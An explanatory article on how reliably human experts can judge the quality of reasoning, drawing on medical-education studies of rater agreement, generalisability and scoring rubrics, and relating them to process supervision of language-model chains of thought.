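# Can human experts reliably judge the quality of a reasoning process?

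## What does it mean to judge a reasoning process, and how is the judging tested?

To judge a reasoning process is to decide whether the steps that led to a conclusion were sound, which is a separate question from whether the conclusion was right. Medical schools and licensing bodies make such judgements about students and doctors, and researchers have studied their methods since at least the 1960s. Developers of AI language models now collect similar judgements about the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Both fields need to know how far they can trust the judgements of their raters, the people who score the reasoning.

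### Process and outcome

The quality of a doctor's reasoning does not always match the outcome, as two patients with shortness of breath in Dutch hospitals show. One had an abnormal heart rate. The doctor should have ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to rule out a rhythm disorder, but did not. The patient turned out to have no rhythm disorder, so the doctor missed no diagnosis. The other patient had cryptogenic organising pneumonia, a rare lung disease that is hard to recognise. The doctor followed a correct process but still missed the disease, and the right diagnosis came a week later.

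*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) drew both cases from a review of 247 patient records. Seven recently retired internists (specialists in internal medicine) first agreed on the steps a doctor should consider when a patient is short of breath. Four of them then reviewed the records, one reviewer per record, and noted every reasoning fault that had contributed or could have contributed to a diagnostic error. They set the threshold for a fault low. A diagnostic error meant a diagnosis that was unintentionally delayed, wrong or missed.

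| | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reasoning fault | 28 | 135 | 163 |
| No reasoning fault | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| All records | 34 | 213 | 247 |

Diagnostic errors were more common in records with a fault (17%) than in records without one (7%), and records with an error held more faults on average (4.7, against 1.9 in the rest). But in any single record, the outcome was a poor guide to the process, since 135 of the 213 records without a diagnostic error (63%) contained at least one fault. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) calls errors like the missed pneumonia "no-fault" errors, which stem from things outside the clinician's control, such as a disease that presents in an unusual way.

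How often a right answer rests on bad reasoning depends heavily on what the rater counts as bad. Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, had 148 medical students in Munich diagnose virtual patients and justify each diagnosis in writing. Of the students' 1,135 correct diagnoses, 92% came with a correct explanation, 7% came with an incorrect one, and 1% were guesses. These results are far from the Dutch figure of 63%, but the two teams counted different things. The Dutch reviewers looked at what a doctor did and failed to do, and one omitted question could count as a fault. The Munich researchers looked for false statements in a short justification and recorded a guess only if the student admitted it.

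Sometimes a rater must estimate a probability to tell a good process from a bad one. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and suggested trying a constipation medicine first to spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. The medicine did not work, and a scan the next day showed an obstruction caused by a hernia. A panel of experts debated whether the physician had made an error. Most thought the scan should have been done a day earlier if the hernia had been likely from the way she first presented. If it had been very unlikely, waiting could count as good practice. The panel had to estimate that likelihood after learning how the case ended.

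### The parts of clinical reasoning

*Clinical Reasoning Assessment Methods*, a 2019 scoping review of 377 articles by Daniel, Rencic and colleagues, defines clinical reasoning as a skill, process or outcome in which clinicians observe, collect and interpret data to diagnose and treat patients. The review divides clinical reasoning into seven components. The right-hand column below illustrates the components with an invented patient.

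| Component | What the clinician does | Example: a breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, reads the record | Asks about fever and chest pain, orders an X-ray |
| Hypothesis generation | Looks early on for diseases that could explain the findings | Thinks of pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung |
| Problem representation | Forms a picture of the relevant facts that fits into a short summary | "Older smoker, two days of worsening breathlessness and fever" |
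| Differential diagnosis | Lists the candidate diagnoses | Pneumonia, then clot, then heart failure |
| Leading diagnosis | Settles on a disease probable enough to treat or test for | Pneumonia |
| Diagnostic justification | Uses the evidence to defend the choice against the alternatives | Fever and the X-ray favour pneumonia over heart failure |
| Management and treatment | Decides what to do next | Antibiotics and a follow-up visit |

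A rater can see some parts of a doctor's reasoning far better than others. An ordered test appears in the record, but a hypothesis may occur to a doctor within seconds and without deliberate thought. Justification is visible because the doctor says it or writes it down, but Daniel and colleagues note that people often produce it because somebody asks for it, and that it may not be part of the original reasoning. Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019), in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, observe that clinical teachers often end up assessing the end point because they cannot see the process. They also warn against assuming that a correct final answer reflects sound reasoning.

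Specialists disagree about what clinical reasoning includes. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, found 110 other terms for it in 625 papers, some naming a process ("pattern recognition") and others an outcome ("diagnostic accuracy"). When pairs of reviewers on their team each screened seven papers for relevance, agreement within a pair ranged from 14% to 71%. The team suspected that its members had different ideas of what clinical reasoning was. Screening papers is a different task from grading a doctor, but raters who differ about what they are grading will probably differ about the grade. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, therefore ask designers to state whether an assessment scores the process, the outcome or both.

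### Reasoning written by language models

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Under outcome supervision, developers train a model on its final answers alone, so a right answer earns credit whatever the reasoning behind it. Under process supervision, they train it on judgements of its individual steps. In the basic form of this method, a person labels each step of a solution as, for example, correct, neutral or wrong. Developers can use these labels to train a process reward model, a second model that predicts whether a step is good and can score far more text than people have time to read. Outcome supervision has the same weakness as grading doctors only by their diagnoses, which would reward a doctor who skipped a needed ECG but got the diagnosis right, and penalise one who worked carefully but missed a rare pneumonia.

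Reasoning steps usually have no answer key, though final answers often do. Software can verify each inference in a formal mathematical proof, but not in an ordinary-language argument about what a fever and a cough make likely. Somebody has to judge whether each step was reasonable given what was known at that point. Developers can have another model label the steps, but then they need human judgments to check its labels. Medical examiners also lack an answer key for the soundness of a student's thinking.

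Researchers who read model reasoning must choose between judging the process and judging the outcome, as Zwaan and colleagues did. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* examines the reasoning of an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, on the medical image questions it answered wrongly. The researchers separated failures to take in the image or text from failures of logic after the model had apparently read both correctly. Because they read only the reasoning behind wrong answers, their analysis cannot show how often the model reached a right diagnosis through faulty reasoning.

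### Reliability: whether raters agree

An assessment is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. For judgements of reasoning, the most important form is inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent raters of the same work agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It overstates their reliability, because two people giving verdicts at random will still agree some of the time.

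Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts of reasoning. Each calls 80 of them sound, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each had assigned verdicts at random while keeping to that 80% rate, both would have said "sound" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the transcripts and both would have said "unsound" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68, and so:

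κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

The raters achieved three-eighths of the agreement available beyond chance. The counts explain why this is so much lower than their raw agreement of 80%. Both raters said "sound" on 70 transcripts, both said "unsound" on 10, and they disagreed on the other 20. Each rater flagged 20 transcripts as unsound, and the other agreed on only 10 of them. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each category when one verdict is rare. Here it is 87.5% for sound reasoning and 50% for unsound reasoning, and the second figure is the relevant one when a rater's job is to catch bad reasoning.

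Kappa varies with the mix of cases. If each rater had called half the transcripts sound, the same 80% agreement would have given a chance level of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.60. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. The calculation above is Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, which uses each rater's own rate of "sound" verdicts. A version that treats chance as a fair coin toss would give the original 100 transcripts a kappa of 0.60. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore cautions that kappa values cannot be reliably compared across studies. Researchers nevertheless use standard labels for them, commonly "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60.

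The Dutch record review shows all this with real experts. Zwaan and colleagues had a second internist independently review 25 of the records.

| Question put to both reviewers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the record contain a reasoning fault? | 76% | 0.28 |
| Was the diagnosis correct? | 84% | 0.51 |
| Did the patient suffer harm? | 88% | 0.34 |

The question about harm had the highest percent agreement but not the highest kappa. Few patients were harmed, so two reviewers who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 82% for harm and about 67% for each of the other two questions.

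The table also offers only thin evidence that experts agree better about outcomes than about reasoning. Reviewers agreed about outcomes in 21 of 25 records (84%) and about whether the reasoning contained a fault in 19 (76%), a difference of two records, and the confidence interval for the kappa on faults runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The kappa also covers only whether a record contained any fault, which a larger sample would not fix. The researchers could not calculate agreement on which fault it was because the number of possible faults had no limit. Two reviewers could therefore agree that the reasoning was flawed but have entirely different flaws in mind. That kind of disagreement is a serious problem for process supervision, which attaches a verdict to a particular step.

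Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores on a scale, such as marks out of ten, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Scores vary because some students reason better than others, because some examiners mark more harshly, and because of noise. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the people or texts scored. If differences between students account for 6 units of variance, examiner harshness for 1 and noise for 3, the ICC is 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

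An ICC therefore depends on the students as much as on the examiners. If the same examiners marked students who were more alike, with only 2 units of variance between them, the ICC would drop to 2 out of 6, or 0.33, even if the examiners marked just as carefully. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, note that reliability is typically lower in more homogeneous groups. A published ICC also depends on whether it refers to one examiner's score or to an average over several. Averaging two examiners' scores in the first example would halve the variance from harshness and noise and raise the ICC to 0.75.

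### Validity: whether the scores mean what they should

Raters can agree and still be wrong. If two raters passed every transcript longer than 300 words and failed the rest, their kappa would be 1, meaning perfect agreement, but their scores would measure only length. Real raters' shared errors are less obvious, such as an outdated belief about a disease or a preference for confident prose, but no measure of agreement can detect an error that all the raters share.

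Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Reliability contributes to it, since a score that depends mostly on who did the marking cannot say much about the reasoning. Medical educators commonly use a framework that the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1989, which sorts validity evidence into five kinds:

- Content: whether the tasks and scoring criteria match the thing the assessment is meant to measure. A rubric for clinical reasoning that never asks about alternative diagnoses would do badly here.
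- Response process: whether the people taking and marking the assessment do what its designers intended. Researchers might ask raters to think aloud, to find out whether they follow the argument or skim for the conclusion.
- Internal structure: how the parts of the assessment relate to one another and to the whole. Inter-rater reliability belongs here.
- Relations with other variables: whether scores rise and fall with other measures as they should. Experienced doctors ought to outscore students, for example.
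- Consequences: what good or harm follows from using the scores.

In *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education*, 63% of the studies examined relations with other variables, the most common kind of validity evidence, and 47% examined internal structure, the second most common. Cook and Hatala use a blood test to show why those two are not enough. The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it is often raised in men without cancer, leads to needless biopsies, and finds many cancers whose treatment does not help the patient. The test is still useful for following men already treated for the disease.

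The PSA example also shows that validity belongs to a particular use of a score in a particular group, not to the test itself. Gordon and colleagues give the example of an exam used to decide whether medical students pass a paediatrics placement. Evidence supporting that use would not justify using the exam to license paediatric residents. Likewise, evidence that doctors can grade a student's case notes does not establish that they can grade a language model's chain of thought.

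## How closely do examiners agree when they score clinical reasoning?

Two examiners who score the same piece of clinical reasoning usually agree only moderately, though published agreement figures range from barely better than chance to above 0.9. Much of that range reflects differences in what researchers measured, especially whether the second score came from a new examiner judging the same work or from work with a new patient.

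### Seven ways of judging reasoning

The scoping review by Daniel and colleagues covers 377 articles on assessing clinical reasoning in medical students, residents (doctors training in a specialty) and practising physicians. The team searched seven databases up to February 2016 and sorted the articles into 20 groups, 19 for recognised methods and one for experimental ones. Some methods had more than 60 articles and others had three. The team did not grade the quality of the studies, so its summaries of reliability mix strong studies with weak ones.

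Several of the methods need no judge. A multiple-choice examination is scored with an answer key, and its reliability typically exceeds 0.85 over six to eight hours of testing, but it records only which answer the candidate chose. The seven methods below require a person to judge the reasoning. The details come from the review's appendix, *Summary Descriptions of Clinical Reasoning Assessment Methods From a 2016 Scoping Review*, by Daniel, Rencic and Durning.

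| Method | What the rater sees | How the rater scores it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral examination | Spoken answers to questions about a written case, an actor playing a patient, or a real patient | Itemised scale or one overall rating | Low to moderate, but can be high with about five hours of testing |
| Long case | The candidate's account of a real patient, and answers to questions | Traditionally an unstructured mark | Extremely poor for one case; four cases with two raters each to pass 0.7 |
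| Direct observation | A trainee at work with a real patient | Rating scales, checklists or comments | Varies widely between raters; 12 to 14 observations to reach 0.8 |
| Oral case presentation | A trainee's spoken report on a patient | Overall impression, itemised scale, or classification of the language used | Quite high with one structured tool, poor for classifying language |
| Chart-stimulated recall | A trainee's note on a real patient, then answers about the thinking behind it | Rating scale or checklist, or no score | Moderate for the note alone; unknown how many encounters a high-stakes decision needs |
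| Think-aloud | A transcript of what a trainee said while working on a case | Coding of the transcript, usually without a number | Coders find it hard to agree |
| Written notes | A trainee's written assessment of a patient | Overall rating, checklist or rubric | Generally fair to moderate |

The best-known form of direct observation is the mini-clinical evaluation exercise, or mini-CEX, in which a supervisor watches a trainee with a patient and rates several skills, including clinical judgment. Most direct observation tools are not designed specifically to assess reasoning, and the observer has to infer much of it from what the trainee does. The figure of 12 to 14 observations therefore applies to ratings of clinical skill in general.

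Two of the methods that failed try to get closest to the reasoning itself. In the first, judges listened to case presentations and sorted each into one of four classes according to its language. For example, they considered whether the speaker had turned the patient's story into abstract medical contrasts, such as one painful joint against several. The judges were inconsistent with one another despite extensive training, and Daniel and colleagues conclude that the technique is generally infeasible. Other researchers tried a similar approach on written notes, but the notes held too little evidence of reasoning to classify.

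The second method that fails is think-aloud, in which a participant voices unfiltered thoughts while solving a case and researchers transcribe and code the recording. Of the seven methods, it yields the text most like a model's chain of thought, because participants produce the commentary as they work. It has no settled scoring system, and coders find it difficult to agree. Educators mostly limit it to research and low-stakes assessment.

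There is less evidence on chart-stimulated recall, in which an evaluator reads the trainee's note and then spends part of a 25-to-35-minute session asking why the trainee made each decision. The moderate agreement in the table was among investigators with six months of training, and it covers only their reading of the charts. The interview adds information that the chart does not contain, but it is subject to the same biases as any oral examination.

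Examiners can agree well on one part of an examination and poorly on another. *The long case and its modifications* (Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Wass and Jolly in the final examination of a London medical school. One pair of examiners watched each candidate take a patient's history, and a second pair heard the candidate present the case.

| Part of the examination | Inter-rater reliability, checklist | Inter-rater reliability, overall rating |
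|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Presenting the case | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Examiners agreed less on the presentation, where candidates have to interpret their findings, and agreement fell much more on the checklist than on the overall rating. Agreement between examiners doesn't establish whether checklists measure the right thing.

A structured form does not guarantee agreement either. In 1997 the physician F. Gleeson published a guide to a ten-item record for marking long cases, but did not report the record's reliability. In *Inter-rater Reliability of Objective Structured Long Examination Record* (Shah, Baig and colleagues, 2018), two groups of examiners used it to mark 105 students. Kappa was 0.019 and the ICC was 0.413. The two statistics can differ this much because kappa in its basic form counts only identical marks as agreement, and examiners who seldom give identical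 marks can still rank students in a roughly similar order.

### Candidate, case and rater

Agreement between examiners is only part of what an examining board needs to know. The board also has to ask whether the candidate would have scored the same with a different patient. Generalisability studies deal with both by splitting the variation in scores into parts:

- Candidate: some candidates reason better than others across the board. This is the part an examination is meant to measure.
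- Case: some cases are harder for everybody.
- Rater: some raters mark everybody more harshly.
- Candidate × case: a candidate does unusually well or badly on a particular case, beyond what its general difficulty explains.
- Candidate × rater: raters put the candidates in a different order.
- Remainder: everything the design cannot separate, including noise.

A follow-up calculation, called a decision study, predicts how reliable an examination would be with more cases or raters. It divides each source of error by the number of times the examination samples it. With four raters, for instance, the candidate × rater part shrinks to a quarter. As with the ICC, reliability is then the share of the remaining variation that comes from differences between candidates. If the board only wants to rank candidates who all faced the same cases and raters, it can leave out general case difficulty and rater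 harshness, which affect everyone equally, but it has to count them if it has a fixed pass mark.

In *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* (2020), Haring, Klaarwater and colleagues filmed 15 medical students at a Dutch university hospital, each taking a history from one real patient. Each student then wrote a summary, a problem list, a differential diagnosis and a justified leading diagnosis. Six clinicians with qualifications in medical education, none of whom was supervising the students at the time, scored all 15 encounters. They used an 11-item form for the video and a five-item form for the written work.

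For a single rater, the ICC was 0.32 on the observation form and 0.36 on the written form. The sources of variation show why:

| Source of variation | Observation form | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 12% | 16% |
| Rater's general harshness | 4% | 8% |
| Student × rater | 23% | 24% |
| Items and their combinations with students or raters | 21% | 20% |
| Remainder | 40% | 33% |

The six clinicians disagreed about which students had reasoned well, and this disagreement accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between the students did. Differences in how harshly the clinicians marked had little effect, and correcting for them would not have reduced the disagreement.

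The decision study predicted that six raters would bring the observation form above 0.7. The published percentages reproduce this result. Averaging over 11 items reduces the student × item part from 5.5 to 0.5 and the remainder from 40 to 3.6, which gives:

One rater: 12 / (12 + 0.5 + 23 + 3.6) = 0.31

Six raters: 12 / (12 + 0.5 + 3.8 + 0.6) = 0.71

Haring and colleagues conclude that both forms are reliable, but this holds only for scores averaged across six raters for the observation form or seven for the written form. Each rater spent about 32 minutes on the video and the observation form, so scoring one student's encounter with a reliability above 0.7 would take more than three hours of clinicians' time. The supervisors' ordinary grades for clinical reasoning in the same encounters did not correlate significantly with scores on either form.

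Each student in the Dutch study saw one patient, so the student's share of the variation mixes general ability with how well that patient happened to suit the student. The second part can be large in long-case examinations, where a candidate traditionally spends 30 to 60 minutes alone with a patient and then presents the case to examiners. Ponnamperuma and colleagues report a study of a postgraduate examination with 85-minute cases. With two cases per candidate, general ability and the candidate × case interaction (how well a particular case suited a particular candidate) explained similar shares of the variation.

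Medical educators use the term "case specificity" for the finding that doing well on one clinical case predicts little about the next. In a 1996 letter to *The Lancet*, the physician A. Dugdale imagined having prostate cancer that a doctor failed to diagnose, and remarked that it would be small consolation to learn the doctor had done brilliantly in an examination on multiple sclerosis.

An invented example shows why adding examiners cannot solve the problem. Suppose scores from one long case with one examiner have a variance of 100 units, with 40 from general ability, 40 from the candidate × case interaction, and 20 from examiners and noise. Adding examiners would remove at most the last 20 units and leave the interaction unchanged.

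| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One case, one examiner | 40 / (40 + 40 + 20) | 0.40 |
| One case, ten examiners | 40 / (40 + 40 + 2) | 0.49 |
| Six cases, a different examiner for each | 40 / (40 + 6.7 + 3.3) | 0.80 |

Ten examiners can establish very precisely how a candidate did on one case, but with only one case the reliability can never rise above 0.50. Six examiners on six cases are far more reliable. This also agrees with the postgraduate study, which estimated that candidates would need at least five or six long cases to reach a reliability of 0.8, and six would take eight and a half hours.

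In the same example, two examiners watching the same performance would agree with an ICC of 0.80, because the candidate's ability and the candidate's luck with the case both affect the performance they see. A paper could therefore accurately report an inter-rater reliability of 0.80 for an examination whose result has a reliability of 0.40.

The relevant figure depends on the purpose of the rating. A labeller who marks the steps of a model's solution is judging whether that solution is sound, so what matters is how closely raters agree on the same text. Case specificity becomes a problem when a few rated solutions are used to judge how well a student or a model reasons in general.

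Ponnamperuma and colleagues cite one study that found the long case less dependent on luck, the only one they found against a large body of contrary evidence. In that study, Olson analysed six years of marks in four disciplines and found that one long case predicted performance in all four well enough, except for borderline students, who needed two. Pass-or-fail decisions are hardest for those students. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* gives a less favourable estimate from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians' examination. One long case had a reliability of 0.36 in the examination and 0.22 in practice sessions, where examiners had less training and the format was looser.

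In some studies, the effect of the case cannot be separated from the effect of the examiner. In *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017) tested a viva, or oral examination, for osteopathy students in Australia. Fifteen students each rotated through five ten-minute stations. At each station an examiner revealed a patient's history in three stages and asked how the student interpreted it, which diagnoses were possible and why. The five examiners had received a manual, a training video and a 90-minute session.

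The reliability of the total score over five stations was 0.53. Differences between students accounted for 10% of the variation, differences between examiners for 18%, and the interaction between student and examiner for 21%. But each examiner handled only one case, so an "examiner" effect could equally come from a harsh examiner or a hard case. Vaughan and colleagues think the examiners are the more likely source, because earlier work had found the cases comparable in difficulty. That supports attributing the 18% to examiners, but not the 21%, since two equally difficult cases can still suit different students. The examiners also taught on the students' programme and may have known how the students usually performed.

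### How many ratings are enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.25 and k = 12, this gives 3 / 3.75 = 0.80. Turning the formula round gives the number of ratings needed for a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

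If a single observation has a reliability of 0.25, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes (0.80 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.20) = 12 observations. Daniel and colleagues report that the mini-CEX needs 12 to 14, so the reliability of a single mini-CEX observation is about 0.25 or slightly less.

The first few extra ratings raise reliability most. If one rating has a reliability of 0.25, two ratings give 0.40, four give 0.57 and eight give 0.73. Reaching 0.90 takes 27 ratings, more than twice as many as reaching 0.80. Few decisions need that much precision about every trainee. Daniel and colleagues note that four or five observations may be enough for a trainee who is clearly well above or below the standard.

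The formula makes the other results comparable. The table uses the single-rating reliabilities above and, for the osteopathy viva, one calculated back from the five-station figure.

| Assessment | What changes between ratings | Reliability of one rating | Ratings needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long case, examination | Patient and examiners | 0.36 | 8 |
| Dutch observation form | Rater only | 0.32 | 9 |
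| Mini-CEX | Patient, usually observer too | 0.25 | 12 |
| Long case, practice | Patient and examiners | 0.22 | 15 |
| Osteopathy viva | Case and examiner | 0.18 | 18 |

Vaughan and colleagues reached the same figure of 18 stations through a decision study. The rows are still not equivalent, because nine raters on the Dutch form would give a dependable score for one encounter, whereas eight long cases would give one for a candidate.

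Estimates for a single method also vary between settings. Haring and colleagues cite research in which the mini-CEX needed from 5 to 60 raters to reach a reliability of 0.7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of one rating in those studies ranged from about 0.32 down to 0.04. The recommended 12 to 14 is a reasonable planning figure, but a programme that adopts the mini-CEX could need far more.

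The formula also assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. If all the raters share an error, such as a preference for fluent speakers, adding more raters will not average it out, but the formula will still predict higher reliability.

### R-IDEA, a rubric for written reasoning

Grading written notes is the closest match in medicine to grading a model's finished reasoning, since the rater has only a text to go on. Raters of notes disagree about how strict to be, which details are relevant, and whether to reward completeness or conciseness. The R-IDEA rubric is meant to settle such questions in advance. Schaye, Miller and colleagues published it in 2021, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, as a revision of an earlier rubric called IDEA. R-IDEA applies to the part of a hospital admission note where the doctor assesses the patient and sets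 out a plan.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| I: interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms that interpret the findings |
| D: differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for an implied or vague list of candidates, two for an explicit list in order of likelihood |
| E: explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding in its support, two for two or more |
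| A: alternative diagnoses explained | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding about at least one alternative, two for two or more |

A total score of 6 or more out of 10 counts as high-quality documentation of reasoning. Four physicians set this threshold using the Hofstee method. Each named the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they could accept. The researchers averaged these limits and found where the resulting compromise line crossed the distribution of scores. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many notes the panel was willing to fail.

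Of 252 notes by 30 residents and fellows (doctors in subspecialty training), 53% scored at least 6 points. The writers did well on the summary, averaging 3.4 out of 4 points, but badly on explaining alternative diagnoses, averaging 0.5 out of 2. The summary is worth so many points that a note with a complete summary and a ranked list of diagnoses would score 6 without explaining any of the diagnoses.

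Three of the physicians independently scored 50 of the notes, and their ICC was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). In an early round with the original IDEA rubric, the ICC had been 0.55. Schaye and colleagues credit the improvement to clearer descriptions of what earns each point. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the earlier figure came from only 15 notes and had a confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.84.

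By the second measurement, the raters also shared a detailed understanding of the scoring that no rubric fully conveys. They belonged to the panel that wrote R-IDEA, and over three rounds and 90 notes they had met to discuss every discordant rating and agree on changes. Other faculty learned to use R-IDEA after a 15-minute overview and found it easy, but the study did not measure how well they agreed.

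It is also unclear whether 0.84 is the reliability of one rater's scores or of three raters' average scores, because the paper does not state which kind of ICC it used. If it is for the average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.64 for a single rater.

The panel scored only whether a note displayed reasoning. They could not check whether the reasoning was accurate because they did not have the patients' full charts. Raters will probably agree more readily on how many findings a writer cites in support of a diagnosis than on whether those findings really support it, because counting is easier.

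### How reliability can be both 0.9 and 0.3

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported even higher agreement in *Application and evaluation of a virtual patient system*, a test of training software on 38 orthopaedic graduate students at a hospital in Guangzhou. Two senior orthopaedic physicians independently rated each student's mini-CEX encounters at five points over three months. The ICCs for their ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across all the skills, and from 0.82 to 0.91 for clinical judgment.

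These results are far higher than the Dutch ones. Case specificity cannot explain the gap, because the raters in each study scored the same encounters. Averaging explains at most part of it. Xu and colleagues describe their ICCs both as single-rater values and as based on the mean of two ratings. If they are based on the mean, a single rater's reliability for clinical judgment would be 0.69 to 0.83, still about twice the Dutch figure.

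The choice of raters is a more likely cause. An ICC from two raters depends on a single pair, and two specialists from the same field, each with more than 20 years' experience, may well share a standard. Six raters form 15 pairs, so disagreements are more likely to appear. Familiarity with the students could also matter. The Dutch researchers chose raters who were not supervising the students they scored. If the two orthopaedic physicians knew their students, a shared impression of each student could have raised their agreement without making their scores more accurate.

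The trend over time fits that possibility. Agreement on clinical judgment rose from an ICC of 0.82 at the first assessment to 0.91 at the last, while the spread of students' scores within each group fell by more than 40%. A narrower spread normally lowers an ICC, so the two physicians' marks must have moved much closer together. They may have learned to apply the scale the same way or formed the same view of each student over the rotation, but the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

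In a Manchester study, *Assessing clinical reasoning in the OSCE*, Régent, Thampy and Singh (2023) compared scoring by clinicians who had built a rubric with scoring by examiners who had not. They developed an oral debrief for the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of short timed stations. After taking a history, the student spends eight minutes explaining the case to an examiner. The seven clinicians who had agreed the rubric scored six videos of simulated debriefs, and 16 ordinary OSCE examiners scored three each. The clinicians' agreement on whether the student was competent was good to very good, with kappas above 0.6. The ordinary examiners' agreement was good on the overall judgement and ranged from fair to good on the rubric's three domains.

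Even the ordinary examiners had an easier task than usual, because Régent and colleagues had scripted the videos to show a failing, a satisfactory or an excellent student. Examiners can agree on these contrasts more easily than on the differences within an ordinary class. The Dutch figures of 0.32 and 0.36 are probably a better guide to agreement among raters who did not help write the rubric and who score ordinary students, although they come from only 15 encounters at one hospital.

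## Do process scores reward good reasoning or thoroughness?

Examiners agree more readily when they count things, such as the questions a student asks or the findings a note cites. But a candidate can raise a score based on counting by doing more, without reasoning any better. Medical examiners faced this problem on a large scale between the 1960s and the 1980s, when many high-stakes examinations awarded points for every step of a simulated case. They later tried scoring only the decisive steps. For steps on which experts disagree, examiners tried crediting each answer according to how many experts chose it.

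### Points for every step

A patient management problem (PMP) is a written simulation of a medical case. The candidate reads a short introduction to the patient and chooses from lists of questions, examinations, tests and treatments. Each choice immediately reveals its result, and some change the course of the case. Daniel and colleagues report that PMPs and multiple-choice questions were the most common formats in high-stakes tests of clinical competence from the 1960s to the 1980s. Examiners traditionally thought that multiple-choice questions measured knowledge, while PMPs measured knowledge and problem-solving together.

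Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem item formats*, describe how the American Board of Internal Medicine scored its PMPs. Each case had 30 to 60 options. A committee sorted them into six categories, which typically carried these points:

| Committee's verdict on the option | Points |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 |
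| Indicated but not essential | +5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

A candidate's raw score for the case was the sum of the points for every option they chose. This resembles process supervision with numerical step labels, except that the committee labelled the steps before any candidate took them.

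A hypothetical case shows how the scheme favours thoroughness. Suppose four options are essential, eight are indicated but not essential, and ten are unnecessary but harmless. An experienced doctor who recognises the disease early chooses the four essential options and one of the eight, and scores 40 + 5 = 45. A student who has no idea what is wrong chooses all 22 and gets a higher score, 40 + 40 − 20 = 60.

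The penalties are too light to prevent excessive testing. If a candidate thinks a harmless test has a probability p of earning 5 points, and otherwise expects to lose 2, ordering it raises their expected score when 5p − 2(1 − p) is above zero. This holds for any p above 2/7, or about 29%, so a candidate trying to maximize their score should order many tests that are probably unnecessary.

PMPs fell out of favor partly because experienced doctors did not always do better on them. Thampy and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Newble, Hoare and Baxter in which experienced clinicians sometimes scored no higher than juniors. Daniel and colleagues add that medical students can outperform experienced physicians on certain PMPs under certain scoring methods, so the scoring was probably part of the problem. *A Criterion-Referenced Approach to Measuring Medical Problem Solving* (1985) supports this. In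 that study, 175 medical students worked through 15 PMPs, and a new index that included an open-ended list of possible diagnoses separated stronger students from weaker ones better than the traditional index did.

Expert panels also struggled to agree on the best path through a case, and without agreement the points had no firm basis. In *Degree of concurrency among experts in data collection and diagnostic hypothesis generation*, Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2004) later measured how much good doctors differ when they work without a list. Six experienced internists each saw actors presenting the same seven complaints. For an average complaint, they collectively gathered 114 items of information and considered 30 diagnostic hypotheses, but only 22 of the items and seven of the hypotheses were common to at least five of the six doctors. A scheme that labels each item right or wrong would have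 to mark down competent doctors for most of their differences.

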